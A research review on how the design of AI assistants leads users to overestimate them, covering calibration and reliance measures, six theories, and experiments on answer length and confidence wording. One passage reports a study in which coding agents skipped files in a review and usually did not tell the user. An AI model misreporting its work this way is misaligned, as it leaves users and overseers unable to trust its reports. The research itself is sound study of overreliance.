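# How the design of AI tools leads users to overestimate what they can do

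## What it means to overestimate an AI tool, and how this is measured

People who use an AI assistant rarely see how it produces an answer, so they judge how much to believe from the product name, the screen and the text. Overestimation means believing that a tool is more accurate or more capable than it is. Underestimation is the opposite error, and users who reject good answers because of it lose much of the tool's benefit. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study both errors, using measures taken mostly from older work on automation and on how people use each other's advice.

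In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California case, a lawyer overestimated what AI tools could do. The lawyer had ChatGPT "enhance" an appeal brief, then ran the text through Claude, Gemini and Grok. The brief reached the court with 21 fake quotations, and the court fined the lawyer and published its opinion as a warning, according to *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* by Mixon, the court's managing attorney. *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel’s AI Hallucinations?* (2025), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports that the opening brief contained only 23 quotations from case law and that some of the cases did not exist. Using the other chatbots was a check of sorts, but a second chatbot that has only the same text to go on adds very little. Verification means comparing an output with something independent of the model's own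 statement, such as a law report.

### Three beliefs and three surfaces

Several mistakes could have led to that filing. The lawyer may have thought that ChatGPT does not invent quotations. He may have known that it sometimes does, but thought these ones were sound. Or he may have thought his usual cross-checking was good enough. The first belief is about the tool in general, the second is about the answer at hand, and the third is about the user's own performance with the tool's help. Studies often mix these beliefs, so a result about one is mistaken for a result about another.

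*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) separated people's beliefs about an AI tool from their beliefs about a particular answer, using a quiz tournament that teamed 23 experienced trivia players with AI systems. In one phase, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer for the team, and the humans could only mute it beforehand, without knowing what it would answer. In the other phase, the humans saw each AI suggestion with a confidence score and an explanation, and decided whether to adopt it. When one system buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence on a question about Christ, its team muted it for the rest of the game. Teams still saw a muted system's suggestions in the other phase, so they could stop trusting it to decide when to answer and still use its suggestions. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting.

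Users' beliefs about their own performance are easier to overlook. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent, an AI tool that edits files, runs commands and reports back. Some of the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks shown on the screen. The researchers told participants at the start that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants submitted 43 solutions that still had such a defect and came with a valid confidence rating. For 34 of these, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A participant could have a sensible view of coding agents in general and still be wrong about whether a particular solution was finished.

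What users go on in forming these beliefs falls under three headings.

| Surface | Example in a chat assistant | Example in a coding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions (name, documentation, advertising) | An airline offers a chatbot on its website under its own name | A product page calls the tool an "engineer" |
| Layout | A fixed line under the text box warns of possible mistakes | A "passed" mark appears next to the agent's code |
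| Output | A long answer explains itself in a confident tone | A closing report states that the agent read every file |

The last example is common in practice. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn’t do* that when agents skipped files in a review, they usually didn't tell the user.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting an output or acting on it. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, underreliance is rejecting correct output, and appropriate reliance is accepting correct output and rejecting wrong output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour and that trust is only one of its causes. People also rely on a tool to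 save time or effort, or to find out what it can do.

Users' trust ratings are loosely correlated with their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' ratings on a trust scale and how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A design that lowers trust ratings may therefore leave people's decisions much as they were. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, similarly argues that a user can express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with her.

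Few experiments observe what happens between a user's attitude to an AI tool and the user's decision to rely on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification and reliance. All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine skepticism. A warning label can fail to change what people accept for several reasons, which would need different fixes. The experimenter often cannot tell whether users ignored the label, took it seriously but did not check, or checked and missed the error.

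### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a user states, for each of N answers, how likely the answer is to be right. The simplest measure of overestimation is a subtraction:

average overestimation = mean confidence − share of answers that are right

A positive result means that the user thinks too well of the tool. The trouble with averages is that too much confidence in some answers can cancel too little in others. User calibration, the match between how confident users are and how often the answers are right, needs a finer measure. The usual one is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, compares confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and averages the differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

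ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin ÷ N) × |mean confidence in bin − share right in bin|

An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each difference, a large ECE can come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mix of both, so a study that reports only ECE has not shown overestimation.

A language model has a confidence of its own, in a limited technical sense. It builds its text from tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each, and researchers can turn these numbers into a probability that the whole answer is right. Users do not normally see it. The calibration gap is the difference between users' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, who coined the term, measure it by comparing the two calibration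 errors:

calibration gap = ECE of users' confidence − ECE of the model's confidence

A positive gap means that the model's internal probabilities track its accuracy better than its readers do.

Discrimination is the ability to tell a tool's right answers from its wrong ones, whatever the average level of trust. The standard measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. The name comes from a graph, but the quantity has a plain meaning. Take every possible pair made up of one right answer and one wrong answer, and count how often the user had more confidence in the right one:

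AUC = (pairs with more confidence in the right answer + half of the tied pairs) ÷ (number of right answers × number of wrong answers)

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Raising every rating by ten points changes a user's calibration without affecting her AUC.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user rates her confidence in each answer, and researchers measure the model's confidence in the same answers. Both confidence measures have only two levels, to keep the arithmetic simple.

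| Whose confidence | Level | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's | 90% | 50 | 41 | 9 |
| User's | 70% | 50 | 39 | 11 |
| Model's | 95% | 70 | 66 | 4 |
| Model's | 45% | 30 | 14 | 16 |

The user's mean confidence is 80% and the assistant is right 80% of the time, so her average overestimation is zero. But her expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.08, because her confidence is eight points too high in one bin and eight points too low in the other. A survey question about general trust would not reveal these errors.

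Her discrimination, however, is poor. Pairing each of the 80 right answers with each of the 20 wrong ones gives 1,600 pairs. She had more confidence in the right answer in 41 × 11 = 451 of them, and equal confidence in both answers in (41 × 9) + (39 × 11) = 798. Ties count as half, so her AUC is (451 + 399) ÷ 1,600, or 0.53, barely better than chance. The same calculations for the model give an ECE of 0.01 and an AUC of 0.81. The calibration gap is 0.07, even though the user and the model have the same average confidence.

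If she checks the 50 answers she doubts, she will find 11 of the 20 errors, only one more than she would expect to find in 50 answers chosen at random. If she instead checks the 30 answers in which the model had low confidence, she will find 16. A general warning that lowered all her ratings by ten points would leave her AUC at 0.53 and raise her ECE to 0.10, so she would be worse calibrated and no better at finding errors.

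### The two-stage experiment

To measure how people use an AI's advice, most researchers ask each question twice. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again, free to keep or change the first answer. Confidence ratings do not show what people do with advice, and final answers alone do not show whether a user who agrees with the tool was persuaded by it or already thought so. The two-answer method comes from psychological research in which a "judge" takes advice from an "advisor", and Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of their 22 experiments.

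Since the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, there are eight possible outcomes. An older way of counting looks only at the advice and the final answer. If a user makes a mistake, the tool happens to make the same one and the user stays put, that method records overreliance, though the advice changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios in 2023 that leave such cases out. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions, which in words are:

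relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user was wrong, the advice was right and the user ended up right ÷ all cases where the user was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user was right, the advice was wrong and the user stayed right ÷ all cases where the user was right and the advice was wrong

A low RAIR indicates underreliance and a low RSR indicates overreliance. In the same invented example, suppose the user first answers all 100 questions alone and gets half of them right, both where the assistant is right and where it is wrong. RAIR is then based on the 40 questions that she got wrong and the assistant got right, and RSR on the 10 that she got right and the assistant got wrong. If she switches to the right answer in 28 of the 40, her RAIR is 0.70. If she keeps her answer in 4 of the 10, her RSR is 0.40. She follows right advice 70%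 of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time, so her behaviour also shows poor discrimination.

Definitions, including the denominators, vary from paper to paper. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) also counts a case as self-reliance when a user was wrong at first and rejected different advice that was also wrong. It then divides the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice, so a score of 1 means that users follow both equally often. The invented user would score about 1.2. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses two cruder measures, which don't depend on whether the advice was good. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer. For numerical guesses, the weight of advice is (final − first) ÷ (advice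 − first). Someone who guesses 600 beans in a jar, hears 800 and settles on 700 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that researchers can also use a person's first answer, given without the AI, to calculate how well the person and the AI could have done by combining what each knew. They can then compare the pair's actual result with that.

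However, the two-stage design makes people think before they see the advice, and not everyone does that at home. Bo and colleagues chose it partly because they wanted paid participants to engage with the questions, and they warn that showing question and advice together can produce artificially high overreliance. Whether the higher figure is artificial depends on which users the participants represent. The two-stage design resembles how a student might try a problem before consulting a chatbot, but the one-stage figure may be more accurate for someone who pastes in a question without having thought about it.

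The scheme doesn't fit chat well. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a long conversation has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects the advice, and that an answer may have correct facts but faulty reasoning. They suggest measuring how much of the model's text the user keeps in the final version, and whether the user opened any sources. Coding agents present the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because the user may never have had a first answer to compare.

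### Why experiments show so many wrong answers

In most of these experiments, the AI is wrong far more often than a product people would pay for. Bo and colleagues gave right and wrong advice equally often, and say that this does not reflect the model's real performance. Steyvers and colleagues used question sets on which the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. The AI in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) was right 71% or 64% of the time, depending on the version. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, two of every three pieces of code were defective by design.

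Supplying errors is a sound way to study whether people notice them, because an accurate assistant makes too few on its own. In the invented example, only 10 questions in 100 could be used to measure resistance to wrong advice, and the number would fall to one if the assistant were right 98% of the time.

It is a poor way to estimate harm. The number of wrong answers that users accept depends on two things:

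wrong answers accepted per 100 = wrong answers per 100 × share of wrong answers that users accept

If users accept 60% of wrong answers, they will accept 30 in an experiment where 50 of 100 answers are wrong, but only about one if the tool gets 2 of 100 wrong. Laboratory results can therefore make harm look many times more frequent than it is in everyday use.

The correction needs more than a lower error rate, because the share of errors that users accept probably changes too. People who search for something rare tend to miss it. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, although they knew the proportion in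 advance. The miss rate fell as such cells became more common. The same tendency probably applies to checking AI answers, though the 51.1% figure does not. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar pattern with code. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a flawless task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The evidence is thin, since those eleven tasks came from only six people, but a tool that is nearly always right gives its users long runs of flawless tasks.

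Laboratory studies are more likely to overstate than understate how often users catch errors in everyday use, and they almost certainly overstate how many bad outcomes occur. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a more capable model's remaining errors will be harder to spot because everything around them is convincing. That seems plausible, but total harm could still go up or down. For example, if errors become ten times rarer and users go from catching half of them to catching none, fewer errors get through than before.

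The AI's error rate also affects which designs look good. Suppose a new layout makes users ten percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the share of appropriate decisions rises by six points (eight gained on right answers, two lost on wrong ones). If it is right 50% of the time, the share stays the same, and at lower accuracy the share falls. Users are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones in any of these cases. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the higher scores may not mean that users became better at telling the two apart.

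Measures of average overestimation have a similar weakness, because they partly reflect which questions the researchers chose. A user may have a fairly accurate idea of how often a chatbot is right on ordinary questions, but she will look overconfident if researchers test her on questions selected so that it is right only half the time and don't tell her. AUC, RAIR and RSR are less affected because each treats right and wrong answers separately, so the proportion of right answers doesn't enter the calculation, though it may still change how vigilant people are.

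The errors can also be unrepresentative. About a third of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI instead of running one. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that deliberately inserted misinformation does not fully capture the errors a model makes by itself. An inserted error may be easier to notice than a natural one, or harder if the researchers took care to make it plausible.

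## Theories of why presentation changes what users believe

Changing a tool's layout or wording can change how much users believe its answers without making those answers any more or less accurate. Researchers have offered six main theories of why. Several may be true at once, and most broadly predict that a more polished tool will seem more capable, so they are easier to tell apart by the evidence that would count against each.

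### Users infer reliability from the display

One account comes from research on automation in settings such as aviation and industrial plants. John Lee and Katrina See argued in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that trust should match what a system can do, but that operators rarely observe this directly. They infer it from how the system has performed, how it seems to work, and what its designers meant it for. Their trust will match the system's reliability if the display gives good evidence on these points, but otherwise it will depend on whatever the display shows. Lee and See also described "poor resolution", in which large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

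If they are right, signs of reliability should change users' beliefs much more than text without such signs. An experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* fits this. Participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 on a seven-point scale, against 5.6 when it was low), while adding explanations made no measurable difference to their confidence. The same tendency makes a faulty display harmful whether it overstates or understates confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found that users were more likely to accept advice given with high stated confidence, even when it was wrong, and that poorly calibrated low confidence led them to reject correct advice.

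The account is weaker at explaining what happens when users learn how a system works, which ought to help them judge it. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested text with deliberate language errors. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched one that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. A pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite, so the result needs a larger test. It is still plausible, because a writer can know how language models work in general without knowing which suggestion is faulty.

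### Fluent text feels true

Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "fluency", and people tend to treat it as a sign that the information is true. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz demonstrated this by showing people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones more often than that.

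Fluency also affects whether people think they have understood. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites Koriat and Bjork's finding that people are strongly overconfident about material that feels fluent. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) adds that instant, fluent answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check. This matters more with chatbots than with human writers, because a person's clumsy prose is at least a weak sign of poor understanding, while a chatbot usually writes smoothly whether or not it is right.

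The fluency account implies that smoother text will make users more likely to believe both right and wrong answers, without helping them tell the two apart. Evidence that smoother text helps users spot errors, or that awkward text leaves their confidence unchanged, would count against it. The evidence so far is mixed. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and the students were not reliably more confident in right diagnoses than in wrong ones. But correct explanations brought no significant improvement, although fluency should have made those more convincing too.

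In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism more directly by having 559 people solve ten logic problems in the style of the US law school admission test (LSAT) with an AI's help. One group saw only the AI's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning trace, and a third saw the full trace before the answer. Summaries raised trust and made the tool more pleasant to use, but scores stayed the same. All three groups overestimated their scores. In a statistical analysis, traces were linked to overestimation through how appealing people found the tool, not through how much they trusted it. The researchers take this as support for the fluency explanation.

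That path rests on correlations, and people may enjoy the tool more because they think they are doing well. Overestimation was also largest with full traces, which are not easy to read. Users in that group scored lower than those who saw only answers, which would widen the gap even if their self-estimates did not change. A proper test would measure how easy users found the text to read instead of assuming it.

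### Cues trigger beliefs about machines

S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Penn State, proposed in *The MAIN Model* (2008) that features of an interface trigger rules of thumb about what to believe. One is the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are precise and objective. A robot icon or a score with two decimal places may bring that belief to mind, and the user then applies it to the answer without much thought.

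Unlike fluency, this mechanism depends on what the user already believes. A machine-like cue should raise trust among people who think machines are accurate and have little effect on people who don't. It should also raise trust more for arithmetic than for advice on a bereavement. If a cue had the same effect on everyone and for every task, something else would have to explain it.

The heuristic might also explain why trust can collapse, since people who expect a machine to be perfect have more trust to lose when it makes a mistake. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people abandoned simple algorithms after minor mistakes and punished them more harshly than they would a human adviser. But a theory that can explain both high and low trust is only useful if researchers specify in advance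 when each should occur. For example, they could predict that trust will start higher for an adviser labeled as a machine and drop further after the first error.

### Users weigh the cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as the result of a choice. People compare the costs and benefits of engaging with a task with those of simply accepting the AI's answer. In a simple version, a user checks an answer when

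p × L > c

Here p is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the time and effort needed to check. This assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only a share d of errors, the left side becomes p × d × L.

Suppose a wrong answer would lead to 120 minutes of rework for a user, and a reliable check takes five minutes. Checking is worthwhile if she thinks more than about 4% of answers are wrong. If she thinks 2% are wrong, she will accept the answer. Now suppose a link takes her straight to the relevant passage and cuts the check to one minute. The threshold falls below 1%, so she checks, even though her opinion of the tool hasn't changed.

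| Term | Layout that discourages checking | Layout that encourages checking |
|---|---|---|
| p, believed chance of error | A green "passed" mark | A low confidence score next to the answer |
| L, loss from an error | An "undo" button | A notice that the next step deletes files permanently |
| c, cost of checking | Sources in one long list at the end | A link from each claim to the passage behind it |
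| d, share of errors a check finds | The agent's own summary of its changes | A line-by-line view of the changes |

Some of these effects are sensible. An undo button makes errors easier to reverse, so a user who checks less because of it may not be making a mistake. More generally, a failure to check does not prove that a user overestimates the tool.

The other accounts mostly concern how reliable users believe the tool is. This one predicts that changing the loss from an error or the effort of checking should alter overreliance even if beliefs about the tool stay the same. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected overreliance. If overreliance came from a fixed bias towards believing machines, the money would not have affected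 it.

In their reasoning-trace experiment, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues say the theory predicts that effortful explanations reduce overreliance. The inequality implies the opposite, because the effort of working through an explanation adds to c. Scores were lower with full traces, as the inequality would suggest, but this is weak support because the full traces came from a different model than the one the other two groups used.

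### People generalise from one answer to the next

Nobody can test a chatbot on everything, so users see it handle a few questions and guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, gave this idea a formal shape. Let t(x) be 1 if a model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it does not. An ordinary benchmark measures

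benchmark accuracy = sum over all questions of p(x) × t(x)

where p(x) is now the fixed share of question x in the test. In everyday use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on the model:

accuracy in use = sum over all questions of h(x | f) × t(x)

Here h(x | f) is the share of question x among the questions people give to model f. People choose these questions based on a belief, b(x | x′, f), which is how likely they think the model is to get x right after they have seen its answer to another question, x′. A simple user might give the model every question for which this belief exceeds some threshold.

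A more capable model can then do worse on the questions it receives. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, two models both answer all arithmetic questions correctly. Model A can do nothing else, and its user realises this. Model B can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, and its user concludes that it can do all mathematics. If there are 100 arithmetic questions and 50 of each kind of calculus, Model A receives only the arithmetic and gets 100% right, while Model B receives everything and gets 75% right. Model B's user still gets 50 more correct answers than Model A's, so she is worse off only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps her. Vafa and colleagues prove more generally that if one model correctly answers every question that another does, and neither is always right or always wrong, there is some pattern of human choices about what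 to ask under which the stronger model has the lower accuracy in use.

To find out how people generalise, the researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its response to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. They made no change for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to prompt a revision. They then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when beliefs would change. It achieved an AUC of 0.81, which means that people generalise in fairly regular ways. The predicted chance of revision was higher after a wrong answer (0.46) than after a right one (0.32).

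The last step compared these predicted beliefs with the actual performance of eight models. For a user who hands over any question with a better than 50% chance of success, GPT-4's score for matching people's expectations was the highest of the eight, at 0.569. For a cautious user who requires 99%, its score was the lowest, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca's was the highest, at 0.392. A stronger model probably gives people more successes to generalise from, so they expect more of it on the questions it still gets wrong.

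This reversal is smaller than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong. It is roughly the average doubt people would have about those questions, so it hardly improves when a model makes fewer errors. People would be about one percentage point less doubtful about GPT-4's failures than about Alpaca's, but they could still accept fewer wrong answers in total from GPT-4. The finding also concerns models that are several generations old.

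Unlike Vafa and colleagues, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) compared beliefs about AI with beliefs about people. In *Human Learning about AI*, they used school mathematics problems, of which ChatGPT (version 3.5) got 82% right and people 67%. ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem, but participants still expected it to struggle with the same problems that people did. For every ten-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of success by about 6.5 points for a human and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

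Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether presentation affects projection. Participants could assign easy and hard problems to people or to an AI, and saw the results of 60 such choices before making a final decision. People were better at the easy problems and the AI at the hard ones, so the best choice was to split the problems that way. For 59 participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers as a chatbot does, and the instructions described it as an active agent. For another 58, it was a neutral "black box". In their final decision, 34% of the participants with the human-like version gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% of those with the black box. The black-box group also chose the best split more often (73% against 55%).

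This result fits poorly with a simple version of the machine heuristic, in which people should trust a tool more when it is overtly machine-like. However, the groups were small, and the experiment cannot show which of the human-like features mattered.

Projection can also lead people to underestimate a tool. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents equally useless answers. Some were based on a misreading of the question that a person might make, and others on one that no sensible person would make. The second kind reduced parents' belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the first, and fewer parents then chose to receive a link to it (39% against 49%), although most of its answers were good.

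Another experiment found less evidence of projection in people's behaviour. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, then let them bid for its help with new ones. If people project human difficulty onto AI, failures on simple diagrams should lower their opinion of the tool more than failures on complex ones. Average bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a questionnaire about AI's usefulness, however, failures on simple diagrams lowered ratings more. Projection may therefore affect how people rate a tool more than how much they will pay for it.

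### Users credit themselves with the tool's work

The sixth account concerns users' opinions of themselves. Koch (2026) argues in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that AI improves people's output faster than their understanding, and that people judge their ability by their output. An experienced programmer might make a related mistake about speed. In a trial by the research organisation METR, AI tools slowed developers down, but the developers believed the tools had sped them up.

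The study most often cited for this is *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). In the first of two experiments, 246 people answered 20 LSAT questions with ChatGPT-4o. They got 13.0 right on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample without AI, but thought they had got 16.5. Their confidence was only a little higher for right answers than for wrong ones (82 against 77 out of 100, AUC 0.62). People who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated themselves slightly more.

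The second experiment included its own comparison group and offered a bonus for accurate self-assessment. Participants with AI answered 13.3 questions correctly and estimated 17.1, while those without AI answered 9.7 correctly and estimated 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by almost four questions, so AI raised scores and self-estimates by about the same amount. Koch's account of a widening gap relies on the first experiment, whose comparison group came from older research.

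Participants in the first experiment thought, on average, that ChatGPT alone would have scored about 17.7, though a few wild guesses may have inflated that figure. It actually scored 13.7. They estimated their own score without AI at 11.6 both before and after the task. If using the tool had made them think they were smarter, the second estimate should have been higher. The simpler explanation is that they overestimated ChatGPT and assumed their joint score would be nearly as high as the one they expected from it.

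Some evidence supports shared credit, however. The 31 participants who described the AI as a partner, with phrases like "we did this", overestimated their scores by 5.1 questions, compared with 3.8 among the 145 who said they relied on it heavily. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues also cite studies in which people overestimated the benefit of a sham AI, which suggests that the effect can occur without fluent answers.

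AI use does not always lead to overconfidence, either. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) asked 704 learners to predict their scores on a six-question final test. Learners in every group underestimated their scores, by 0.5 questions with ordinary AI help and 0.9 without AI, and the groups did not differ significantly. People who do overrate their own ability may rely on AI too little, as Koch notes in discussing *Knowing About Knowing*.

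The effects on confidence are much larger when the advice is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the AI they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

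In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when it was available. Across the groups that had no money at stake, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it, so some people must have missed questions they would otherwise have got right. The third experiment also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. If the scale is read as a percentage, people without AI were almost perfectly calibrated on average (28% of their answers were right), while those with AI overestimated by about 66 points.

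Some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. With AI available, they still answered 98% of the questions in the third experiment and got 17% right, losing an average of about six cents a question. Yet their confidence was 73.5, so by their own estimate answering was a good bet. The inequality for checking may still hold, because participants underestimated the chance of error. The payments did lead people to consult the AI less often and give more right answers. In a later experiment with a reminder next to every question, the payments raised the share of questions people declined from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among people without AI.

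The film experiments cannot show whether participants overestimated themselves or the AI. The confidence question was about "your answer", and someone who copied the AI's answer may have been confident only because they trusted the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people confuse a partner's knowledge with their own, as earlier studies found with internet searches, but they also list trust in the AI and a wish to save effort as possible explanations. Asking participants how well they would do on similar questions without the AI would help to separate these explanations.

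### Higher trust as a correction

None of these theories shows that users start with too much trust. If models improve faster than people's opinions of them, users may start out too sceptical, and a design that raises trust will bring their estimates closer to the truth. For example, a user might have formed her view of a chatbot when it got 60% of her questions right, and still estimate 65% now that it gets 90% right. A friendlier layout that raised her estimate to 80% would make it more accurate, though the same layout would have misled her before the chatbot improved.

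The bids in the diagram experiment are consistent with such scepticism. A successful diagram earned 50 cents, so a person who expected the tool to succeed nine times in ten, and who didn't mind risk, should have bid 45 cents. People who had just watched it succeed nine times in ten bid 27 cents on average, and those who had watched it succeed five times in ten bid 21. A 40-point difference in the tool's record moved bids by only 12% of the prize, which looks like what Lee and See call poor resolution. However, participants had to write their own prompts, and they may have bid low because they doubted themselves or disliked the gamble. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model of a technology that improves over time, projection first delays adoption and then, once people adopt the technology, leads them to use it for too much.

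As models improve, expectations that were once too high can also become accurate. Expecting 17 or 18 right answers out of 20 overestimated ChatGPT-4o, but it would be accurate for a model that scored that well. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried newer models on their film questions, all of them failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Confidence of 76 might have been reasonable for people using those models. No one has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

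The argument has limits because a uniform rise in trust does not help users tell when a tool is reliable. A tool's abilities are uneven, so one person may underestimate it at programming and overestimate it at recalling details from films. Judging whether a design change corrects or misleads users therefore requires comparing their expectations before and after the change with the accuracy of the model they are using on each task.

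## Experiments on how answers are written, explained and sourced

Researchers usually test a feature such as length, tone or sources by preparing versions of an answer that differ in that feature and comparing how people respond to each. The most useful experiments report results for right and wrong answers separately.

### Length

In one experiment on the calibration gap, Steyvers and colleagues asked 179 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answers were right. Each person judged 40 answers, either from GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 to multiple-choice exam questions, or from GPT-4o to trivia questions. The shortest versions gave no reasons, only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Short explanations had a median length of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones 64 to 115.

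People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. There was strong evidence that long explanations raised confidence more than short ones, as the data were 25 times more likely if length mattered than if it didn't. The evidence was even stronger that short explanations raised confidence more than a bare phrase, but a short explanation adds a reason as well as words. The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare phrase.

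Both figures are close to chance, partly because the researchers attached "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" to answers regardless of whether they were right. The wording therefore didn't indicate accuracy, and anyone who followed it did worse. Another 122 people, who saw the models' ordinary explanations, reached an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Among people who judged GPT-3.5's answers, those who thought they knew a topic well did not do measurably better than the rest.

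Steyvers and colleagues think that people use length as a shortcut instead of weighing the content. The shortcut works to some extent with human writers, because a person who knows nothing about a subject usually struggles to write 100 words on it. Training may make the problem worse, because developers adjust models to suit people's preferences and people tend to prefer longer explanations. But the longest explanations in the experiment were only about a paragraph long. An answer of several pages might impress readers more, but it would also give them more chances to spot a mistake.

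### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues used the same ratings to estimate what would happen if a model's wording reflected its internal confidence. They assigned "I am not sure" to answers where the model's confidence was below a lower threshold, "I am somewhat sure" to those between the lower and an upper threshold, and "I am sure" to those above the upper one. They then kept only the ratings from participants who happened to have seen the wording that matched the model's confidence in that answer.

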